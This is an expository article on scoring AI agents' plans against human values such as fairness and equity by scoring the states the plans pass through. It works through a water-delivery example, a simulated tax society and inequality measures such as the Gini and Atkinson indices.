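# Scoring an agent's plans against values such as fairness by scoring the states they pass through

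## What does it mean to score a plan against a value?

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Planning programs route delivery vans and draw up hospital rotas, and they usually compare candidate plans by cost, time or chance of success. The people affected by a plan often also care about things such as whether it treats them fairly or keeps them safe. Since the early 2000s, researchers have looked for ways to make programs account for such values. "Value" here always means a human value such as fairness, equity or safety, never a number. One family of methods gives each situation that a plan would pass through a number for how well that situation realises the value, then combines the numbers into a single score for the plan.

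### A truck and two villages

Suppose a truck carries water to two villages, A and B, with 100 inhabitants each. Both start with 20 litres per person in their tanks. The truck makes one trip a day for four days, and each trip adds 20 litres per person to one village's tank. For simplicity, the example ignores water consumption.

One plan serves the villages in the order A, B, A, B, and the other in the order A, A, B, B. Both deliver 8,000 litres, half to each village, and leave each village with 60 litres per person. But under the second plan, A's stock triples before B receives anything, so B's inhabitants would have reason to complain.

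A simple measure of equity that reflects the complaint is the stock per person in the poorer village divided by the stock per person in the richer one. It is 1 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap widens.

| Day | Alternating plan (A / B) | Score | Two-and-two plan (A / B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 / 20 | 1.00 | 20 / 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40 / 20 | 0.50 | 40 / 20 | 0.50 |
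| 2 | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 60 / 20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 60 / 40 | 0.67 | 60 / 40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 60 / 60 | 1.00 | 60 / 60 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | 0.83 | | 0.70 |

The plans have different means because they differ on day 2. Comparing only the total delivered, or only the last day, would not show this difference.

### States, plans and policies

A *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. In the toy case, two numbers are enough. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version with four villages, where a state consists of the litres per inhabitant in each village, the position of the truck and the water left in it. The description is complete only relative to the model, so if the modeller leaves out which village has the clinic, no later calculation can recover that fact.

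An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving a load to B. A *transition* is a triple consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. The set of states S, the set of actions A and the set of transitions T together form what computer scientists call a labelled transition system, (S, A, T). *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) models the world this way, as does most later work in this line of research.

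A *plan* is the sequence of actions that the agent intends to take. Carrying it out produces a *trajectory*, which many papers call a path: the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state, which makes it more flexible than a plan. If a landslide closes the road to B on day 2, the plan has no action for that event, but a policy still gives one for whatever state results.

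The *Markov decision process* is the standard model of decision-making over time. For each state and action, it specifies the probability of every possible next state and a number called the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Both truck plans reach the state 60 / 40 on day 3. In a Markov model, the two situations are identical from then on, even though B has waited longer under one plan.

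### Two meanings of "value function"

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns, through trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Its textbooks use the term "value function" for something quite different from a measure of fairness. The standard definition, as *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) gives it, is

V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | S₀ = s ].

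V_π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows policy π. The factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A related function, Q_π(s, a), gives the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then follows π, which helps a program choose between actions.

A score of how fair a state is, by contrast, doesn't involve a forecast or a policy. To avoid confusing the two functions, one can call the fairness score the *state-level value function*, written f_v for a value v, and call V_π the *expected-return function*. Some papers call f_v a semantics function.

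In the truck example, a state has one equity score, but its expected return depends on what the agent will do next. After day 1 the stocks are 40 / 20, and f_v of that state is 0.50 whatever happens next. If the reward for each trip is the equity score of the state it leads to, and γ is 1, an agent that goes on to alternate can expect a return of 1.00 + 0.67 + 1.00 = 2.67 from this state. An agent that serves A again can expect 0.33 + 0.67 + 1.00 = 2.00.

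Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues link the two functions in this way by rewarding the agent, for every action, with the equity score of the resulting state. The expected-return function then forecasts future equity. Writers who use one word for both functions can easily go from saying "this state is fair" to saying "this state is a good place from which to pursue fairness", but a badly unequal state may well be a good place from which to pursue fairness.

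### The three steps

With this vocabulary the method comes down to a short recipe.

1. Choose f_v, a function that gives each state a number for how well it realises the value v.
2. Predict the trajectory s₀, …, sₙ that the plan produces, and compute f_v for each state in it.
3. Combine the numbers with an *aggregation function*, such as the mean or the minimum: score(plan) = agg(f_v(s₀), …, f_v(sₙ)).

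The steps call for different kinds of knowledge. Choosing f_v means agreeing on what equity is in water distribution. That agreed meaning, expressed as a function a machine can compute, is the *grounding* of the value in that domain. The second step needs a model that can predict what the truck's trips will do. If chance plays a part, a single plan can produce several trajectories, and the designer also has to combine their scores, usually by weighting each by its probability. The third step again requires an ethical judgment, about whether a good day for B makes up for a bad one.

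Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a trajectory with an excellent mean score can still leave a village, at some moment, without the water it needs for basic purposes. They therefore add minimum conditions on the states, and a plan that meets them is an *admissible plan*. If the truck ratio must never fall below 0.4, the two-and-two plan fails on day 2 and the alternating plan passes.

Once plans have scores, an agent can search for the best one. With four trips to split between two villages, there are sixteen possible plans, few enough to check by hand. The four that restore equality on day 2 and again on day 4 tie for the highest mean score, 0.83. With thirty trips, there are more than a billion plans. Because the number of plans grows so quickly, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of trying every plan.

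### The assumption about consequences

Scoring states makes sense only if the states that actions bring about reflect the value. Sierra and colleagues state this assumption and call it consequentialist, after the family of ethical theories that judge an act by its outcomes. If one can say how good the world was before and after an action, one can say whether the action was an improvement. They adopt this view largely for convenience, because it lets a program compute what counts as "better". They also concede that it ultimately commits them to commensurable values, which can be weighed against each other on a common scale, though not to any particular way of weighing them.

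Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, take the inference further. If an outcome respects a value, they count both the behaviour that produced it and whatever selected that behaviour as aligned with the value. The behaviour may have been selected by a personal belief or by a *norm*, a rule such as a tax that changes which actions are allowed or what they lead to. Extending the verdict from the behaviour to what selected it seems hasty. A driver who sets out to short-change B but takes the wrong road might still produce the alternating trajectory by accident, and nobody would call his reasoning fair.

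The assumption also departs from the psychology behind it. Osman and d'Inverno collect ten definitions of values from earlier writers, and several of them, including those of the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, mention modes of conduct as well as end states. Honesty is an obvious example, because an operator who lies to B about the delivery schedule can leave the same litres in the same tanks as one who tells the truth. A designer can add an entry to the state that records the deception, so that f_v can count it. But this has to be done case by case, and the designer must foresee which facts about conduct will matter.

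### Where the idea came from

The oldest root of scoring plans against values is the study of argument. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon dealt with disagreements in which neither side can prove the other wrong. He proposed that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances, so whether an attack on it succeeds depends on how the two sides' values compare. Such models assumed it was known which changes of state promote which values. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values* (2010), Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues objected that people dispute exactly this, because they give the same value different meanings. They defined a value as an order of preference and supplied forms of argument that agents could use to debate that order.

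*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, a follow-up by the same group, calls such an order a perspective. Safety ranks outcomes by how safe they are, and fairness ranks them by how fair they are. The ranking may be incomplete, so that some outcomes can't be compared. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also start from this kind of ranking, then replace it with numbers to simplify the computation. The numbers give any two states a definite order and a definite distance between them, which the ranking lacked.

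Psychology provided the account of what values are. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes them as beliefs tied to emotion that refer to desirable goals, reach beyond particular actions and situations, serve as standards for judging actions, policies and people, and stand in an order of importance. His theory distinguishes ten:

- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- achievement and power
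- security, conformity and tradition
- benevolence and universalism

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. For instance, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies across from benevolence. The circle has two axes, one between self-enhancement and concern for others, and one between openness to change and conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same continuum into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. Concern for a fair share of water would fall under universalism, which covers the welfare of all people.

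Computer scientists took two ideas from this theory. Values apply across situations, so one standard can apply to every state of a model. People also rank their values, so an agent needs a *value system*, which ranks or weights several values at once. The theory does not supply f_v, because Schwartz measures how important universalism is to a person, not how well 60 / 20 realises it. Not everyone in the field accepts a fixed list of values. Osman and d'Inverno prefer to ask the people concerned, and they report that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia hold categorically different values.

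Research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people act in a shared environment, combined these ideas. At a 2019 workshop on responsible AI agents, Sierra and colleagues presented a model for scoring norms. It averages how much each transition improves matters with respect to a value, over the trajectories that a norm makes possible. One of their formulas for equality is the change in the ratio used in the truck table. It would give both truck plans an average of zero, because each plan starts and ends at perfect equality and its losses and gains cancel. Scores attached to states do not cancel in this way. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used functions on states and aggregation functions, still to design norms. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then applied the same tools to the plans of a single decision-maker.

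### Why write the score down?

Instead of scoring plans against a stated value, a designer could train a program to copy what experienced dispatchers do. Computer ethics calls methods that learn from examples bottom-up, and those that start from stated principles top-down. Copying is attractive because people often recognise a fair allocation more readily than they can define one, and a good dispatcher's record contains judgements that no formula covers. But the record also contains habit, convenience and error. If past drivers avoided B because the road is bad, a program that imitates them will avoid B too, and its designer may never learn why.

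Van der Weide and colleagues give two practical reasons for being explicit about what a value means. Designers have to communicate their wishes to the agent, and the agent may have to justify its decisions to other people. In their example of buying a house, "fun" means living near the centre to one buyer and living near nature to another. If the buyers break "fun" down into things like location and noise, they can argue about those parts instead of only exchanging conclusions.

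Osman and d'Inverno describe a case in which the written meaning of fairness has to change. In one mutual-aid community, fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A second community, set up to support older people, adopts the same software. Its older members ask for help and rarely volunteer, so the old condition would classify them as unfair, and the community redefines fairness as an even division of work among the volunteers. It can do so because the first definition is a written condition that someone can read and replace. A program trained on the first community's behaviour would have carried over the old rule without a written condition to edit. Revisions like this may be normal. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) conclude from a survey of the literature that value alignment is an ongoing process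 between people and machines.

A written score can still be wrong. The truck ratio gives a perfect 1.00 to a state in which both villages have only one litre left per person. A villager can find this fault in a minute with pencil and paper, and say what the formula should have included.

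## How does a qualitative value become a function on states?

Using the truck ratio means assuming that any two states are comparable, that the difference between them has a definite size, and that no state could score above 1. A designer who isn't ready to assume all this can start with fewer assumptions and add the others one at a time.

### Ranking the states

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with the least demanding form, a *preorder*, which is a ranking that may be incomplete. They write s ⊑_v s′ when state s′ is at least as good as s with respect to the value v. Every state must be at least as good as itself, and if s′ is at least as good as s and s″ is at least as good as s′, then s″ must be at least as good as s.

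Suppose the villagers agree only that a more equal split is better and that it is better for the poorer village to have more water. One state then counts as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on both criteria. 40 / 40 beats 40 / 20 by this test. But the test does not rank 60 / 40 against 30 / 30, because the first gives the poorer village more water and the second is more equal. To rank them, someone has to decide how many litres equality is worth, and the villagers may never have agreed on that.

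A preorder that ranks every pair is a *weak order*. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) uses a weak order to define how well things align with a value, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same definition to whole trajectories. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead starts with a function that assigns real numbers and derives the ranking from it. For a finite set of states, both approaches allow the same rankings, since any weak order can be turned into a function by giving the worst states a 0, the next worst a 1, and so on.

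Numbers obtained like this give the order of states but not the distances between them. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 express the same ranking as scores of 0, 1 and 100. The difference doesn't matter when an agent compares single states, but it does when the agent averages scores. Suppose one plan spends two days at a truck ratio of 0.50, and another spends one day at 1.00 and one at 0.10. The means are 0.50 and 0.55, so the second plan wins. Taking the square root of every ratio preserves the ranking of states, but the means become 0.71 and 0.66, so the first plan wins. Averaging scores therefore requires some reason beyond the ranking to think the distances are right.

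### Grading the difference between two states

Sierra and colleagues introduce degrees by grading pairs of states. For an agent α and a value v, Prf^α_v(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much α prefers s′ to s. It is positive if α prefers s′, negative if α prefers s, and 0 if α is indifferent. The number depends on α because they treat values as belonging to individuals, so an inhabitant of A and an inhabitant of B may grade the same delivery differently.

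They tie these preferences to a set Φ_v of properties relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, Φ_v might contain equal salaries and equal parental leave. It would not contain the property that engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros. The preference then depends on how well each of the two states satisfies the properties:

Prf_v(s, s′) = h( P(s ⊨ Φ_v), P(s′ ⊨ Φ_v) ).

Here P(s ⊨ Φ_v) is the degree to which s satisfies Φ_v, and h turns the two degrees into a preference. Sierra and colleagues left the definitions of P and h for future work. This is a large omission, because P and h would turn the qualitative idea into a quantity. If women earn 90% of what men earn but parental leave is equal, a designer still has to decide what degree of equality that amounts to. In their worked example, they write formulas for the preferences directly.

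The gap was still open two years later, when Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restated the model for Markov decision processes. They note that preferences might not be additive and that nobody has yet validated the formalism empirically. In their example, a car can be in a safe, unsafe or accident state. With respect to safety, the move from safe to unsafe counts as −0.2 and the move from unsafe to accident as −0.4. If preferences are additive, an accident is worse than safe driving by 0.6. But the definition of Prf doesn't require this, so a passenger could rate the move from safe to accident at −1.

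Adding up is exactly the condition for replacing graded pairs with one score per state. One can write Prf_v(s, s′) as f_v(s′) − f_v(s) if and only if, for any three states,

Prf_v(s, s′) + Prf_v(s′, s″) = Prf_v(s, s″).

Differences between scores satisfy this condition. For the converse, let s* be any reference state and define f_v(s) = Prf_v(s*, s). Then f_v(s′) − f_v(s) = Prf_v(s*, s′) − Prf_v(s*, s), which equals Prf_v(s, s′) by the condition. A different choice of s* adds the same constant to every score, so the preferences determine the differences between scores but not the zero point.

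Of the four formulas that Sierra and colleagues offer for an agent's view of equality, the change in the truck ratio meets the condition. Another one does not:

Prf(s, s′) = (x′ − x) / max{x, x′},

where x and x′ are the agent's own accumulated gains before and after. (It is an odd reading of "equality", since it ignores what anybody else has.) An agent that goes from 3 to 6 and then from 6 to 12 collects 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. An agent that goes straight from 3 to 12 collects only 0.75. No f_v can reproduce these numbers, because the same improvement earns more credit in two instalments than in one.

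A fall from 12 to 3 scores −0.75, so a round trip from 3 to 6 to 12 and back to 3 scores a total of 0.25, even though the agent ends where it started. This loop can't occur in the repeated game that Sierra and colleagues simulate, because accumulated gains never fall. But where wealth can also fall, a planner that added up these preferences could keep raising its total by repeating the loop. If each preference were instead the difference between two state scores, every round trip would sum to zero.

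### One number for each state

Montes and Sierra drop the pairs and score each state directly. Their semantics function f_v: S → [−1, 1] gives about −1 to a state that strongly opposes the value, 0 to a neutral one and +1 to one that strongly promotes it. They leave the choice of function to the system's designer, who must choose again for each domain. For example, equality in tax policy may mean redistributing wealth, while between partners it may mean splitting the household chores evenly.

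Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow f_v to take any real number, with higher numbers for states that promote the value more, and explain in a footnote that the bounds on Montes and Sierra's original scale served to model promotion and demotion. An unbounded score could be, for example, litres per person in the poorer village. A score of 40 is then better than 20, but the 20 alone doesn't tell anyone whether the state is good or bad. On Montes and Sierra's scale, a score of +0.2 means that the state promotes the value slightly. Their scale also has a maximum, so a designer has to decide what would count as realising the value completely.

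Montes and Sierra want the bounds mainly so that they can compare values with each other. Without a common range, they argue, it would be hard to tell which of two values a society is pursuing more aggressively. But a common range isn't enough. Two exams may both be out of 100 but differ greatly in difficulty. Saying that a society does equally well on equality and fairness because both score 0.7 requires an argument that the two scales match.

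The notations are also slightly inconsistent. If f_v ranges from −1 to 1, moving from the worst state to the best changes it by 2, which is outside the range of Prf. One has to halve the difference before treating it as a preference in Sierra and colleagues' sense.

### Breaking a value down into properties

A designer still has to find the relevant properties. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, propose doing this by breaking the value down step by step. They draw a value as a *taxonomy*, a diagram with the abstract concept at the top, more specific concepts below it, and properties that a computer can check at the bottom. Each node can have a number for its importance. A concept may sit under several others, as "equal treatment" sits under both "social justice" and "equality". Properties may appear only at the bottom because, they argue, a concrete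 condition can't be more general than an abstract idea.

Their example is the mutual-aid software from the previous section, an app called uHelp through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. The first community to use it consisted of single mothers who wanted to keep out greedy members. The taxonomy can express their idea of fairness, balanced give and take, through either of two properties:

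- p₁ compares how often a member asks for help with how often she offers it.
- p₂ compares how often she asks with how often somebody actually picks her to help.

The choice between them matters to a member who keeps volunteering but never gets picked. Under p₂ she could lose the right to ask for help through no fault of her own, and Osman and d'Inverno imagine the community adding p₁ for this reason. The group supporting older people then added a third property, p₃, which requires the spread of tasks among volunteers to stay within a set distance of a perfectly even spread.

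Every community works from the same general diagram but sets its own importances, on a scale from −1 to 1. The group supporting older people gives p₁ and p₂ an importance of 0 and p₃ an importance of 0.9. After seeing p₃, the single mothers decide they want it too, and they choose 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃. A meaning that one community sets to 0 stays in the diagram, so others can still use it. A concept higher up gets the average importance of the nodes directly below it.

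To score a community, Osman and d’Inverno multiply the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, and average the results. In their illustration, p₁ has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while p₃ has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

The divisor is the number of properties, not the sum of their importances, so a community that fully satisfied both properties would score only 0.75. Dividing by the sum of the importances, 1.5, would give that community a score of 1 and the one in this example 0.63.

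The definition of p₁ has a worse problem. In prose, it says that members should not ask for more help than they offer, but the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1. A member who asks ten times and offers five times therefore satisfies it. This is presumably a slip, and inverting the ratio fixes it, but software that used the formula as printed would favour the members the single mothers wanted to keep out. Osman and d'Inverno have the community agree on the abstract concepts and engineers write the properties, so the community's members might never look at the reversed formula.

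Asking people how important each value is raises the problem of distances again. Osman and d'Inverno concede that people may find it easier to rank values than to give them numbers, but they prefer numbers because computers can reason with them more easily. They describe the range they use, from −1 to 1, as arbitrary. When they consulted three doctors at a hospital in Barcelona, all three ranked justice first, then avoiding harm, then patients' autonomy, then doing good. Converting this order into numbers is easy, but the doctors never said how much more justice matters than autonomy, so whoever does the conversion decides that for them.

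### A simulated tax society

The most fully worked example of state-level value functions is a toy economy that Montes and Sierra introduced in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and extended a year later. They changed Sierra and colleagues' model in two ways. They score only the final state of a trajectory, and they score it from the standpoint of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, instead of combining individual agents' preferences. They consider the second change more significant because it turns a value from something a person holds into a standard for judging legislation. They call the resulting functions "proxies" of the values.

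The society has 200 agents, of whom 10 are tax evaders. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. The model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five segments of 40, from the poorest (segment 1) to the richest (segment 5). A state consists of the wealth and segment of every agent. At each step:

1. Agents pay a fraction of their wealth into a common fund, at a rate that depends on their segment.
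2. Evaders try not to pay. The authorities catch each of them with a fixed probability of at most one half, and those they catch pay the tax plus a fine.
3. The fund grows by 5%. Each segment receives a fixed share, which its members, evaders included, split equally.

The four norms are the tax rates, the redistribution shares, the probability of detection and the fine, and together they contain twelve adjustable numbers. The agents make no decisions, so only the norms and chance affect the outcome.

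Montes and Sierra score equality with the Gini index, which is half the average wealth gap between two agents divided by the average wealth:

f_eq(s) = 1 − 2 × Gini(s).

Fairness, in this model, means that evaders end up poor:

f_fair(s) = 2 × (proportion of evaders in segment 1) − 1.

Both formulas rescale a quantity between 0 and 1 to the range from −1 to 1. Equality is therefore neutral at a Gini index of 0.5, and fairness is neutral when half the evaders are in the poorest fifth. Montes and Sierra don't defend either choice, and the starting society gets odd scores as a result. Its wealth is drawn evenly from 0 to 100, which gives a Gini index of about one third, so it already "promotes" equality (they report 0.34) before anybody has paid any tax. Evaders start out scattered at random, with about a fifth of them in the poorest fifth, so the society scores −0.59 on fairness, which counts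 as strong opposition even though evasion has not yet benefited anyone.

The combined score for the two values is the product of their separate scores. If both scores are negative, the product is made negative too, so that two failures don't count as a success.

The *alignment* of a set of tax rules with a value is the average score of the final state over 500 simulated runs of ten steps each. Montes and Sierra search for the rules with the highest alignment using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of rules. In each round, it repeatedly picks two sets at random and keeps the better one as a parent, then blends the numbers of two parents to make new sets. The five best sets from each round survive unchanged. The search ends when a set's alignment exceeds 0.9, after 50 rounds without improvement, or after 500 rounds.

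They ran the search once for each value and once for the product. A fourth search maximised whichever of the two alignments was lower.

| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for the product | Best for the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
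| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Product | −0.26 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The rules for equality tax everyone at a similar rate, which takes more from the rich in absolute terms, and redistribute the money fairly evenly. Wealth ends up in a very narrow band, with most of the evaders at the top of it. The rules for fairness tax the upper segments heavily, because undetected evaders gather there, and send much of the money to the middle, where most agents are law-abiding. Hardly any money flows into or out of the poorest segment, so evaders who land in it stay there. Many law-abiding agents also become poorer under these rules, but this doesn't affect f_fair, which depends only on where the evaders are.

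The rules for the product are odd in another way, because the second-poorest fifth pays 79% of its wealth at every step, a higher rate than the richest fifth pays. Neither function includes tax rates, so the search did not penalize this.

### Which norms did the work?

To find out how much each norm contributed, Montes and Sierra borrow the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. (The term has nothing to do with human values.) One imagines the norms joining one after another and records how much each raises the alignment when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

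φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |N′|! (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] × ( Algn(N′ ∪ {nᵢ}, v) − Algn(N′, v) ).

Here N is the full set of norms, Algn is the alignment, and the sum runs over every set N′ of norms that leaves out nᵢ, which is eight sets when there are four norms. Leaving out a norm means resetting its numbers to a baseline of no taxes, equal shares, no detection and no fines, under which the society never changes. The Shapley values of the four norms therefore add up to the improvement in alignment over the starting society.

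| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Tax rates account for 0.50 of the total gain of 0.61 in equality, while redistribution contributes almost nothing. For fairness, redistribution contributes about as much as detection and slightly more than the fine, although only detection and fines are aimed at evaders. This supports Montes and Sierra's view that one should measure how well a norm supports a value by the norm's outcomes. A designer who labelled norms by their apparent purpose would probably have listed redistribution as a norm that supports equality.

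The zero for tax rates in the last column is harder to interpret, because a norm may help in some combinations and hurt in others, so that its contributions cancel. A zero proves that a norm is irrelevant only if adding norms never lowers the alignment, and when Montes and Sierra checked every combination, only the rules for equality met this condition. The appendix gives the sum of the column's entries as 0.88, but they add up to 0.83, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

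### Can one set of rules serve both values?

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under given rules if the alignment with every one of them is at least d, so the highest possible d is the lowest of the alignments. It is −0.28 under the rules for equality and 0.60 under the rules for fairness. The degree is higher under the fairness rules because moving evaders down the wealth distribution also happens to narrow it, but narrowing it does not move evaders down.

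The rules for the product reach 0.71, and the rules found by searching directly for compatibility reach 0.74 on both values. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that one could consider this a small improvement. Compared with the rules for the product, the rules from the direct search raise equality by 0.03 and lower fairness by 0.14, even though they combine the highest fine with a joint-highest chance of detection.

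The result also depends on the two scales matching. Suppose the designer had set the neutral point of fairness at a random scattering of evaders, with a fifth of them in the poorest segment, and kept 1 as the maximum. The fairness score would rise from 0.74 to about 0.84. Equality would then be the lower score, which would favor trading some fairness for more equality in the search. A different tax code could have been the best compromise, even if nobody's opinion about taxes or evaders had changed.

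Under the compromise the search found, the agents split into two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and every evader is in the poorer group. The equality score of 0.74 corresponds to a low Gini index of 0.13. Someone might object to a society divided into two classes, but the score doesn't reflect that division.

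## Which formula captures fairness or equity?

A tax society that had split into two classes scored well on the Gini index, but it might have scored worse on another formula. People have argued over such formulas for more than a century. The economist Hugh Dalton opened *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) by remarking that most people wanted less inequality but didn't agree on how to measure it. People still don't agree, partly because a designer has to settle several other questions before choosing a formula.

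### Equality of what, and among whom?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002), an egalitarian favours equality "of some sort", meaning that people should get the same, or be treated the same, in some respect that the definition leaves open. In *Integrating equity and justice principles in water resources modeling and management* (2024), Yalew, Prasad and colleagues split the problem of distributing water fairly into what to distribute, to whom, and how.

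Whether an allocation is equal can depend on whether one compares households or people. Yalew and colleagues present two Indian water projects as strict equality. Pani Panchayat, an initiative that began in Maharashtra in the late 1970s, entitled each family to enough water for half an acre per person, up to 2.5 acres per household, so shares per person are equal for households of up to five. Landless labourers received the same entitlement. A current pilot in the state's Sangli district aims to give every household 5,000 cubic metres a year, which is 2,500 each for a couple and 625 each for a family of eight. The Sangli plan's Gini index is therefore 0 across households but well above 0 across people.

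Economists often adjust for need by dividing a household's income by its number of "equivalent adults". Cowell (2006) explains in *Inequality* that this number can depend on the household's size and on its members' ages and health. Considering need is one common way of distinguishing equity, which gives each person an amount that fits their situation, from equality, which gives everyone the same amount. If village A has a clinic and needs twice as much water per person as B, then a 40 / 20 split is equitable and a 30 / 30 split is not. A designer can apply the same formula to litres divided by need, but somebody then has to specify what each village needs. Other people think shares should reflect desert, meaning what each person has contributed. The single mothers who used uHelp had something like this in mind when they asked for balanced give and take.

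Yalew and colleagues use three imaginary irrigation schemes to illustrate "how" to divide water. Together the schemes need 18.65 million cubic metres in a season, but only 15 million are available. The basic rule gives each scheme a share in proportion to some criterion. The table shows the shares under four criteria, with any water that a scheme can't use going to the others.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C |
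|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Crop (tonnes) | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Water needed (million m³) | 6.25 | 9.00 | 3.40 |
| Equal share per scheme | 5.80 | 5.80 | 3.40 |
| In proportion to need | 5.03 | 7.24 | 2.73 |
| In proportion to crop | 6.25 | 6.06 | 2.69 |
| In proportion to farmers | 2.60 | 9.00 | 3.40 |

Each division treats something equally, whether schemes, units of need, tonnes of crop or farmers, so a formula for equality can't determine which division to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) studies this kind of conflict in an experiment where software agents with opposing theories of justice must agree on an allocation, although no allocation satisfies all the theories.

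### Four formulas

Suppose the designer has settled these questions and has a list of amounts x₁, …, xₙ with mean μ. The *Gini index* compares every pair:

G = (1 / 2n²μ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The *Atkinson index* comes from Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*. It asks what amount ξ, given to everybody, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Cowell gives the standard form:

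ξ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)),  A = 1 − ξ/μ.

The designer has to choose ε, the degree of aversion to inequality. At ε = 0, ξ is the ordinary mean and the index is always 0. Higher values of ε give more weight to people who have little. If ξ is 5 when the mean is 6, the designer would accept losing a sixth of the total in return for perfect equality.

The *maximin rule* scores each distribution by the smallest amount anyone receives and picks the distribution with the highest score. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to those who benefit least.

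*Nash welfare* is the product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. Its nth root, the geometric mean, ranks distributions in the same order.

At ε = 1, Atkinson's ξ is the geometric mean, so it ranks distributions as Nash welfare does. As ε grows without limit, ξ approaches the smallest amount, which is the maximin score. A designer who chooses among the mean, Nash welfare and maximin is therefore choosing how averse to inequality the agent should be.

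Now take four people and two allocations, (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 5, 7, 9).

| | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (3, 5, 7, 9) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.21 | First |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0 | 0.08 | First |
| Smallest amount | 2 | 3 | Second |
| Nash welfare | 16 | 945 | Second |
| ξ, ε = 1 | 2 | 5.54 | Second |

The gaps between the six pairs in the second allocation add up to 20. The double sum in the Gini index counts each pair twice, so G = 40 / (2 × 16 × 6) = 0.21. A state-level function f_v = 1 − G would score the first allocation 1.00 and the second 0.79, although everyone is better off in the second.

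The two Atkinson rows give different results from the same calculation because the index divides ξ by the mean, which removes the information about how much there is to share.

### The properties that separate them

Most proposed indices share some properties. Their value doesn't depend on which person has which amount (symmetry), and it doesn't change when two identical populations are combined. The disputes are about other properties.

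The *Pigou-Dalton transfer principle* requires that any transfer from a poorer person to a richer one increases inequality. A transfer in the other direction therefore reduces it, as long as it doesn't merely make the two swap places. The Gini index satisfies the principle, as does the Atkinson index for any ε above 0. Nash welfare satisfies it when everybody has something. Maximin doesn't satisfy it. For example, moving 1 from the richest person in (3, 5, 7, 9) to the second-poorest gives (3, 6, 7, 8), but the smallest amount is still 3. The truck ratio has the same weakness when there are more than two villages, because it depends only on the richest and the poorest.

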